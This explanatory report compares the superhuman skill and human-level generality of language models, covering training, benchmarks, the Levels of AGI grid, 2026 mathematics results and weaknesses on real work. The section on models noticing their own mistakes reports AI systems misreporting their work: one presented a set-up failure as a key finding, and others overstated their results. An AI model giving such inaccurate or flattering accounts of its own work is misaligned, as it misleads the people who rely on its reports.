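# Superhuman skill and human-level generality in language models

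## Background: how language models are trained and what narrow and general mean

A language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict text, and then to follow instructions, reason through problems and operate software. These models have become extremely good at some things. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, lists recent results that include a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) described leading systems that still had trouble counting the objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering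 from basic errors during long tasks.

Skill is how well a system does a given kind of task. Generality is the breadth of tasks, including new ones, on which it reaches a stated level. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with human-level generality, but definitions differ enough that researchers can disagree about whether it exists yet. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its Astra model had brought about AGI, or nearly so, and that other researchers disagreed.

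### How developers make a model

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and a large model has hundreds of billions of weights. Training adjusts these weights to improve the network's outputs.

The first and largest stage is pre-training. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each position the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. It aims to reduce the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is one in two and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. Grammar, history and chemistry all help predict the next token, so the network learns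 a good deal of each without being explicitly taught them.

Most leading developers publish little about how they do this. An exception is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents the whole training process for a family of current models. The largest has about 375 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them for any one token. The team pre-trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific writing and text in many languages. They then trained it on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents, worked reasoning and records of models carrying out tasks on a computer. Much of the team's training text is synthetic, meaning generated by software.

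Pre-training produces a base model, which *Controllable AI* (2026) describes as fluent and broadly knowledgeable but not yet adapted to any particular task. If it is given a question, it may well continue with three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it on demonstrations, which are examples of requests with good responses, using the same penalty as before. They also have people compare several of the model's answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the preferred sort of answer more likely. This second method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it was used to train the original ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

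Reinforcement learning does not need a human judge if a program can do the judging. In training with checkable rewards, the model attempts a problem, a program tests the result (does the code pass its tests, does the answer match the known one?) and returns a number. Training then raises the average of that number over the model's own attempts. *Controllable AI* writes the aim as

max over θ of E[R(x)], with x drawn from p_θ,

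where θ stands for the weights, x for an output, p_θ for the model's probability distribution over outputs, and R for the reward. The difference from pre-training lies in where x comes from. In pre-training it is text that already exists, and the network learns to match it. Here the model generates x itself, and nobody has to supply a worked solution for it to imitate, although somebody does have to supply a checker.

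This last stage became a major part of training fairly recently. In a review of the year quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that it became the standard new stage in 2025, and that models trained this way came to break problems into intermediate steps on their own. Raschka gives much the same chronology in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, with human feedback as the focus of 2022 and checkable rewards as the focus of 2025. Nearly all strong models now write out such steps before they answer, which uses more computing power per question.

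The K2 Team trained several specialties into a single model. It made five copies of its largest model and used reinforcement learning to train each in a different area: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which included abstaining when an answer was not warranted). It then merged the five copies' weights into one model. The merge takes a few minutes and, according to *K2-Horizon*, keeps most of what each specialist had gained. Finally, the team trained the merged model on demonstrations to address gaps found in testing.

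### What surrounds a model in use

When training ends, the developer fixes the model's weights. Every user gets the same weights, and conversations do not change them. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that many current systems learn only during training or "in-context", meaning from the input they currently have. For example, a model can read the rules of an invented card game and then play by them. Once the rules are no longer in its input, it can't play the game unless other software has kept a copy of them or the developer trains the model on them.

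The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, including the task, any documents, and everything the model has written so far. Training extended the window of the largest K2-Horizon model in steps to 512,000 tokens, the length of several long novels. Long tasks can still exceed a window. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of models as multilingual assistants, some attempts with a window of 131,000 tokens failed only because the record of the work had been cut off. The researchers scored those attempts again with the largest window each model allowed.

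To do anything beyond producing text, a model needs tools, such as a web browser, a calculator or a place to run code, and a harness, which is ordinary software that works in a loop. The harness sends the model the task and a list of the tools. The model outputs text in a set format that specifies an action, such as a web search. The harness performs the action, adds the result to the context, and calls the model again, until the model's output marks the task as finished. The harness may also save notes and add them to the context later, which provides a kind of memory that the weights do not. The model, tools, memory and harness together make up a system. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the distinction with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system built from several models with a chat interface and web access.

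A model's score can depend heavily on the harness. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Kimi 2.6 scored near zero in the harness used for all the other models, so the researchers ran it in a different one. The first result alone would have suggested that the model was useless at the job. Scores on this kind of work measure a model and its harness together, so readers need to know which harness was used.

### Benchmarks and human baselines

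A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics, was the best known for years. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of the field, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on it in March 2023, near the estimated level of human experts, and OpenAI's o1 reached 91.8 percent in 2024. Scores that high left little room to distinguish between strong models. By mid-2026 developers were judging new models mainly on long tasks that involve many actions.

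The scoring rule matters as much as the tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* counts a task as solved if any one of three independent runs succeeds. A system that succeeds half the time on every task would therefore score 87.5 percent, which is a fair measure of what it can do but a poor guide to whether it can be trusted to work unsupervised. Test questions or close copies of them may also appear in the training data, a problem called contamination, so Burnell and colleagues recommend private test sets.

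A system's score means little until one knows how people do on the same test. A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving these people the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools as the system. For general abilities, they propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Evaluators can then report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. Access to tools should match because a system that looks up historical dates on the web shows that it can search, and we would learn little about either the system or people by comparing it with people who must rely on memory.

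Whether a program is "better than humans" can depend on which humans it is compared with. A translation program might translate better than nearly all adults, most of whom do not speak the language in question, but worse than nearly every professional translator. Both comparisons are legitimate.

### Narrow and general on one grid

A chess engine such as Stockfish plays chess better than any human ever has, but it cannot summarize a letter or play checkers. A language model can summarize the letter, draft the reply, translate it and write a program to send it, though the quality ranges from excellent to poor depending on the task. It may play chess badly. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a language model that repeatedly failed at a chess endgame exercise, even though it was a very strong programmer and had already loaded a chess library that could have checked its proposed positions.

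*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known scheme for putting such different systems on one chart. Its two axes are performance, which is how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches the required performance. Ratings depend on what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, and physical work is not required. The examples below are mostly from 2023.

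| Level | Performance required | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: many kinds of non-physical task, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing the work behind a software interface |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals of 2023 |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | No example |
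| 3, Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers, image generators | No example |
| 4, Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | No example |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish (chess), AlphaFold (protein structure) | No example; the name for it is artificial superintelligence |

From Level 2 upward, the percentiles are relative to adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some of them.

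The chess engine is narrow and belongs at Level 5. Musser calls pocket calculators superhuman but narrow, which fits a device that outdoes everyone at long division. Morris and colleagues, however, put calculator software at Level 0 because they reserve that level for things that are not AI.

An average adult is harder to place. Most adults can hold a conversation, plan a week and learn a new card game about as well as other people who do those things, which is Level 2 (Competent). But for drafting a tax appeal or debugging a program, the comparison group is only people with the training, so the same adult is at Level 1 almost by definition. A long enough list of professional tasks would therefore keep nearly everyone out of the Competent row. Genewein and colleagues read that row more loosely, as the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which puts the average adult at Level 2 in the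 general column. Their reading seems closer to what people usually mean by human-level AI.

In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the language models of the day Emerging AGI overall, because they judged them Competent at a few things, such as short essays and simple code, and Emerging at most others. By 2026 models do well on many more tasks and exceed the best people on some of them, but the chart has no exact rule for turning such a mixture into a level. Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or fix the share that a system must pass, saying only that they expected the share to be very high and probably below 100 percent. A hypothetical model might reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 80 tasks out of 100 and outperform every human on 15 of those 80. It would be a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half of the tasks, but still an Emerging AGI if "most" means nine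 in ten.

A model's placement also depends on which tasks are on the list. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Google DeepMind, compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on two tests. On the AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest, the model scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41 percent against a human average of 64.2. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the human scores (3.5 points and 22.8 percentage points) puts the model 1.99 standard deviations above people in mathematics and 1.02 below them in visual reasoning. The two human groups differ, because the paper treats the contest entrants as experts, so the model's lead over ordinary adults in mathematics would be even larger. The next model in the series, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75 percent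 on the puzzles and was above the human average on both tests, so any placement on the grid needs a date.

Two further features of the grid make the placement uncertain. General systems are supposed to be able to learn new skills, but Morris and colleagues left open whether a system must pass certain learning tasks regardless of its other scores. The answer could determine where a model with fixed weights belongs. The grid also has only two columns for breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers classify AI systems. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), divides generality into several grades instead.

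Given these two axes, we can ask how far today's models are from human-level generality, and whether one system can have both human-level generality and superhuman skill. The definitions allow for both, since a Competent AGI may be Superhuman at some of its tasks, but whether anyone can build such a system is a question about training and evidence.

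## What superhuman skill means and where models have it

Superhuman skill is performance on a stated kind of task above that of the best human experts. People also use the word more loosely, and may be comparing a model with the median adult, a working expert, the best living expert, or everything a field has achieved over several decades. They may also disagree about whether the comparison should hold time and cost equal. A model that takes ten minutes to reach a specialist's answer is faster than she is and probably cheaper, but it has not done anything she couldn't do.

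Whether a system counts as superhuman depends on which people we compare it with and what we ask them to do. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and repeatedly improves them, improved on the known results for 23 of 67 mathematical problems. The median adult could not have understood most of the problem statements, and a mathematician from an unrelated branch would not have got much further without a lot of reading. But an expert might have reached any one of the 23 results in a few months. AlphaEvolve was therefore superhuman compared with one specialist working on all 67 problems, but not compared with the right specialist given a few months on a single problem.

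Famous open problems allow the strictest comparison with human experts. The best people in the field have already tried them with as much time as they wanted, so a model that solves one has done something they had collectively failed to do. Obscure open problems are weaker evidence, since perhaps nobody has spent more than a week on them. Human help complicates both cases, because the skill may then belong to the mathematician and the model together.

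### Mathematics

In July 2025, models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. By June 2026, the best model correctly answered six or seven out of ten research-level questions in a test called First Proof (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). By then, models had already solved their first well-known open problem.

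In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model produced a counterexample to this claim, known as the unit distance conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported, and a week later human researchers adapted its core technique to disprove another major conjecture.

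The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, was disproved in July by a counterexample from Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. Such a map passes a local test of whether it can be undone if a certain determinant of its derivatives is a constant other than zero. The conjecture was that every map that passes has an inverse that is also a polynomial map. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted the counterexample on a Sunday afternoon, and mathematicians had verified it by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). They needed only to compute the determinant and find two points that the map sends to the same place. Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

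The Navier–Stokes problem took a much larger system. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. The question is whether, under the standard equations for fluids, motion that starts smoothly can reach unbounded speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that it can. Under a smooth outside force, a fluid initially at rest can develop a vortex that narrows and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. An internal model produced the proof in 88 hours, running as about 10,000 agents at once, each a copy of the model working in a harness.

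OpenAI's staff steered the agents a good deal. They began after hearing a rumor that someone had resolved two Millennium problems. They assigned some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and other groups to disprove it. When a smaller team of agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them that solution to build on. They also shared the most useful insights from each group with the others. GPT-6 Astra, a released model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The result stands, but *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger solution on November 20.

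Staff contributed much less to the 722 papers on 372 open problems that OpenAI released on October 6. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that an internal model produced most of the results in response to a single prompt to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the fullest analysis of the release, reports that the papers fully solved 63 percent of the problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent of the results. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. One of the papers proves that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions.

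Another of the October papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is about the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. Their positions govern how the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all of these zeros lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1, and Riemann proposed that they all sit on the center line, at 1/2. Models got there in three steps:

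- In August an unreleased version of Claude raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. An Anthropic employee had asked it to attempt the whole problem, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) recounts.
- In October OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Until then nobody had been able to clear more than a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip.
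- On November 20 Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, released a proof of the hypothesis itself.

This last proof was a collaboration in which Alpöge steered the search, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one where two ideas might combine, and Claude supplied a key suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which independent mathematicians ran through several proof-checkers the next day. Nobody can read it as an ordinary paper. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026).

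A human may have reached the Riemann result too. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared work on a 900-page proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians, and mathematicians are still working through the draft. If the proof holds up, the best living expert and the best model reached the same result at about the same time, so the Riemann result alone would not put models above every human. It would still be far ahead of what people expected of AI. Williams notes that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, and that a panel of superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) gave a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

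On December 4 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Michael Freedman proved in 1982 that any four-dimensional space with certain basic features of a sphere can be matched to the standard sphere by a continuous, reversible map. The smooth conjecture was that the match can always be made without kinks, so that calculus works in both directions. Proving that a space is a counterexample means ruling out every smooth match, which requires an invariant, a quantity that is the same for any two smoothly equivalent spaces. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample. The six papers describe infinitely many, which the Lean proof does not cover.

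OpenAI's papers also contain a second proof, which uses mathematical objects called lasagna modules. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) recognized in it a research program that Morrison had helped develop. No Lean version of this second proof existed yet, so Morrison set up a public repository and invited people to have their AIs work on it.

*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) argued in August that mathematical progress is hard to measure, because a doubling of papers in some areas is little evidence of their value. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) offered a better measure. It ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. Mentions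 are an imperfect guide to difficulty, but they identify problems that many people cared about and had failed to solve.

Most of the famous results came from internal models, so they are limited evidence about the products people can buy. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes this point about Navier–Stokes, where GPT-6 Astra checked a proof that a more capable system had found. Still, released models are solving open problems. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026), a half-rueful essay by a professor at Ohio State University, describes the new routine of finding a good conjecture that isn't too famous, pasting the statement into Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra with a few words of encouragement, and waiting an hour or two.

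### Physics and computing

The best evidence in theoretical physics comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026), which tested GPT-6 Astra, a released model, on 50 unpublished research calculations. The model reached the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. People supplied well-defined questions. Several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the human solutions contained errors.

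A typical calculation in the set would take a world expert about a day or less, so the model is superhuman here in speed and cost. The set isn't designed to test whether the model can do calculations that experts can't, since experts can finish its problems in about a day. Open problems are a better test of that. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2, also a released model, solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

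An internal Anthropic model produced a proof that refuted two long-held assumptions in theoretical computer science. The first concerns checking whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and researchers had assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. The second is that no method can bring the exponent below 3 for finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Many proofs that other problems are hard rest on one of these assumptions. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the model's proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), which gives exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995.

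The new methods have no obvious practical use. For a list of a billion numbers, the smaller exponent would save less than 2 percent of the steps, even if the new method had no extra overhead. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also saw little immediate use for OpenAI's October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he argued that anyone who harps on this misunderstands mathematical progress. He expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find uses for some of them.

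The record on software flaws is larger and much harder to interpret. Clubic (November 2026) reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI. The August data in *How much has discovery accelerated?* were more mixed. AI was credited in most of the extra disclosures for cURL and OpenSSL, two very widely used open-source projects, but such credits covered only a small part of the rise for Firefox, for Microsoft's products and for the overall databases. Finders may use a model without mentioning it. Severe flaws had increased less than minor ones, and flaws that attackers exploited had increased much less than known flaws overall.

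In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). More than one model found these flaws, and people remain heavily involved because they have to confirm and fix what the models find. Models clearly find more flaws than human security researchers do, but the totals don't show whether they also find flaws that the best researchers would have missed even with enough time to look.

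Genewein and colleagues list the conversion of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, among AI's recent feats. The most impressive thing about the conversion is again its speed. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude while it translated about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. No human programmer comes near that rate. But the task was unusually well specified, because the old program already defined what the new one had to do.

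### Counterexamples, speed and volume

Of the five best-known problems that models have settled, only the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be true. The unit distance, Jacobian and Poincaré conjectures were false, and the Navier–Stokes result shows that smooth fluid motion can break down. This pattern could suggest that models are mainly good at finding counterexamples, which would make their mathematical record less impressive.

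Larger samples don't support this. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21 percent. On the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade, so if anything, people rely on them slightly more. The term "counterexample" also covers very different kinds of work. Anyone with a computer algebra program can check the Jacobian counterexample, whereas the exotic sphere is useless without a deep proof that no smooth match exists.

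Another deflating explanation is that models win by speed and volume, so a large enough crowd of ordinary mathematicians could do the same. This may be partly true of the Navier–Stokes result. The Next Web reported that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars, and the 10,000 agents produced roughly 130 billion tokens of output, or about 13 million each. But Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens in total, about as many as a single Navier–Stokes agent used.

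The estimated cost of a typical October result is very roughly $100 to $1,000, but failed attempts should count too. When OpenAI published ten earlier results from an internal version of Astra, at a stated cost of under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them. In October, the model attempted about 4,000 problems and got results on 372. If every failure cost as much as a success, the cost per solved problem rises to roughly $1,100 to $11,000. The upper figure is perhaps a month's pay for an American mathematics professor. Volume on that scale can't be the main reason the model solved problems that whole fields had failed to solve for decades.

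The October results include 90 problems from a list of the 500 most important in mathematics, as ranked by AI. The model therefore succeeded on at least 18 percent of the problems it tried from that list, compared with 9 percent of the problems overall. This counts against a subtler version of the objection, that most of the 4,000 problems were neglected and any competent person who worked on them would have made progress. That is probably true of some, but if neglect explained the results, one would expect the model to succeed less often on the prominent problems than on the rest.

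Part of the models' skill seems to come from applying known techniques where nobody had thought to try them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a trick of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". The October result on the zeta function is similar, since the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. This could fairly be called recombination rather than invention, but so could much of the best work by human mathematicians, with whom the models are being compared.

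### Whether "narrow" still fits

Stockfish is narrow on the grid of Morris and colleagues. The models in this section have produced results in number theory, topology, fluid dynamics, theoretical physics and the theory of algorithms, and have ported a large program. No single model did all of this, but GPT-6 Astra alone answered nearly all of the physics questions, translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, and scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Calling such a model narrow in the sense that a chess engine is narrow makes the word too broad to be useful.

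But the fields resemble one another. In each, someone had already defined success exactly, by stating a conjecture or by writing the program that the new one had to match. The work consists of manipulating symbols and doesn't require handling objects or persuading anyone. An outsider can usually check the answer without knowing how the model reached it, and often a program can do the checking, which also makes such tasks easy to train on. Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

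Failure also matters less in these fields than in a job like accounting, where someone who failed at nine in ten tasks would soon be fired. OpenAI's model made no progress on about nine in ten of the problems it tried in October, but the day of the release was still perhaps the biggest in the history of mathematics. The failures mattered little because a failed attempt at a proof costs a few hundred dollars and harms nobody.

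## What current models still do badly

Models that solve famous mathematical problems still do a good deal of ordinary paid work badly. This unevenness is usually called "jagged", a word taken from a September 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues on a randomized trial of AI's effects on office work. They described a "jagged technological frontier", where AI did some tasks easily and failed at others that seemed about equally hard. Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence" in July 2024, thinking he had made the phrase up. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note for the American Dialect Society's mailing list, recounts that Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, then pointed Karpathy to it.

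Karpathy gave the example of a leading model that wrongly said 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Models of that period were also notorious for miscounting the Rs in "strawberry", and they kept making this mistake after they could solve some much harder problems. In an interview with Mollick published by Sana Labs, the interviewer said that models could already win gold at mathematics olympiads, but OpenAI had announced only a couple of weeks earlier that ChatGPT could find all three Rs.

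Blunders of this kind no longer reveal much about the best models. In April 2025, Mollick called the leading models "Jagged AGI" because they were superhuman in some areas and so unreliable in others that people often needed expertise to work out where to use them (quoted in Willison, 2025). He used the term again in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), but wrote that the remaining gaps were no longer simple errors or invented facts, which made them harder to describe. The gaps now appear mostly in open-ended work, where nobody has defined exactly what a good result would be.

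### Tests on ordinary work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

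*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They may have done less than 65 percent of the work, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the tasks if an employee had submitted it. In November, Hong tested the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra along with four other models, and none met the standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

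The Remote Labor Index is a larger test that covers a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 freelance projects in 23 fields. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. A model receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product, such as an animated advertisement or a floor plan. Human judges compare the result with a paid professional's version, and the model passes if they think a paying client would accept its work as at least as good.

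| Results published | System | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, the best at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its figure for Fable 5 was originally 16.1 percent. US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元. If the model had failed all 22 remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6 percent. The November scores come from Anthropic's published comparisons, as quoted in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

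In about a year, the best result rose from six projects to about 99, but even the best model still fails at most of the projects. Hinchcliffe rightly warns against reading the latest score as the share of jobs that AI could take over, since a job involves much more than a series of self-contained commissions.

### Judgment and taste

In Epoch's study, models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to decide for themselves what would be useful. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Fable 5.1 was asked to design a graphic and given many examples of Epoch's style, but it produced a chart so crammed with information that it was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

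METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found much the same in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

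Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2 are less systematic, but they show a failure of taste in otherwise excellent work. He asked the model to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. Fable built a website covering all 35 major works on the syllabus and annotated the poems with Auden's own published remarks. Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. When he asked it to explain why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, Fable gave confident readings without considering what Auden had said about them.

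Research demands the most judgment, because researchers have to choose what to try before they know what will work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did not fully solve the task even though they already knew of the method.

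Other results are more favorable to the models. Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 to find an unsolved empirical problem in entrepreneurship research and do original work on it, and Mowshowitz called the resulting work interesting and useful. When Mollick asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month, the model screened 22 ideas. It chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning, and it read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had come up with the plan.

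Weak judgment is the best supported weakness in this section, since Epoch, METR and Mollick all found it on quite different tasks. The main reservation is that the ratings depend on the preferences of a few people, often within one office. Models also seem to improve unevenly in judgment. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2, the stronger model on most benchmarks, is slightly behind the cheaper Opus 5.5 on two benchmarks where a judge rates the finished document, and he also prefers Opus for editing.

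### Noticing their own mistakes

Poor judgment is less of a problem when a model can detect that something has gone wrong, but current models sometimes fail to do so. In Epoch's study, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. A careful researcher would have suspected the set-up, but Astra presented the blanks as a key finding about what the models could do.

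This is worse than an ordinary bug because it would mislead anyone who read only the write-up. The two models that tried to invent a training method also overstated their results. Mollick's complaint about the Auden course was similar, though milder. Fable fixed each problem in minutes once he pointed it out, but it hadn't found any of them on its own.

On the Remote Labor Index, which covers many more projects, the Center for AI Safety found that models tend to be too optimistic about their own work and rarely examine it critically. Its staff added a second copy of the harness's loop, in which a critic model opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief. The first model revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. This improved the results. There were probably many easy improvements to make, since a reader commenting on Hong and colleagues'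 article notes that 35.7 percent of the failures in the index's early results were incomplete or malformed deliverables, which one can often catch by opening the file.

But models are also unreliable critics. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and set its threshold so that it passed about as much of the older models' work as human judges had. It then ran this judge on two newer models:

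- For GPT-5.5 the judge passed 17.9 percent of projects, and people passed 6.25 percent.
- For Opus 4.8 the judge passed 18.8 percent, and people passed 8.33 percent.

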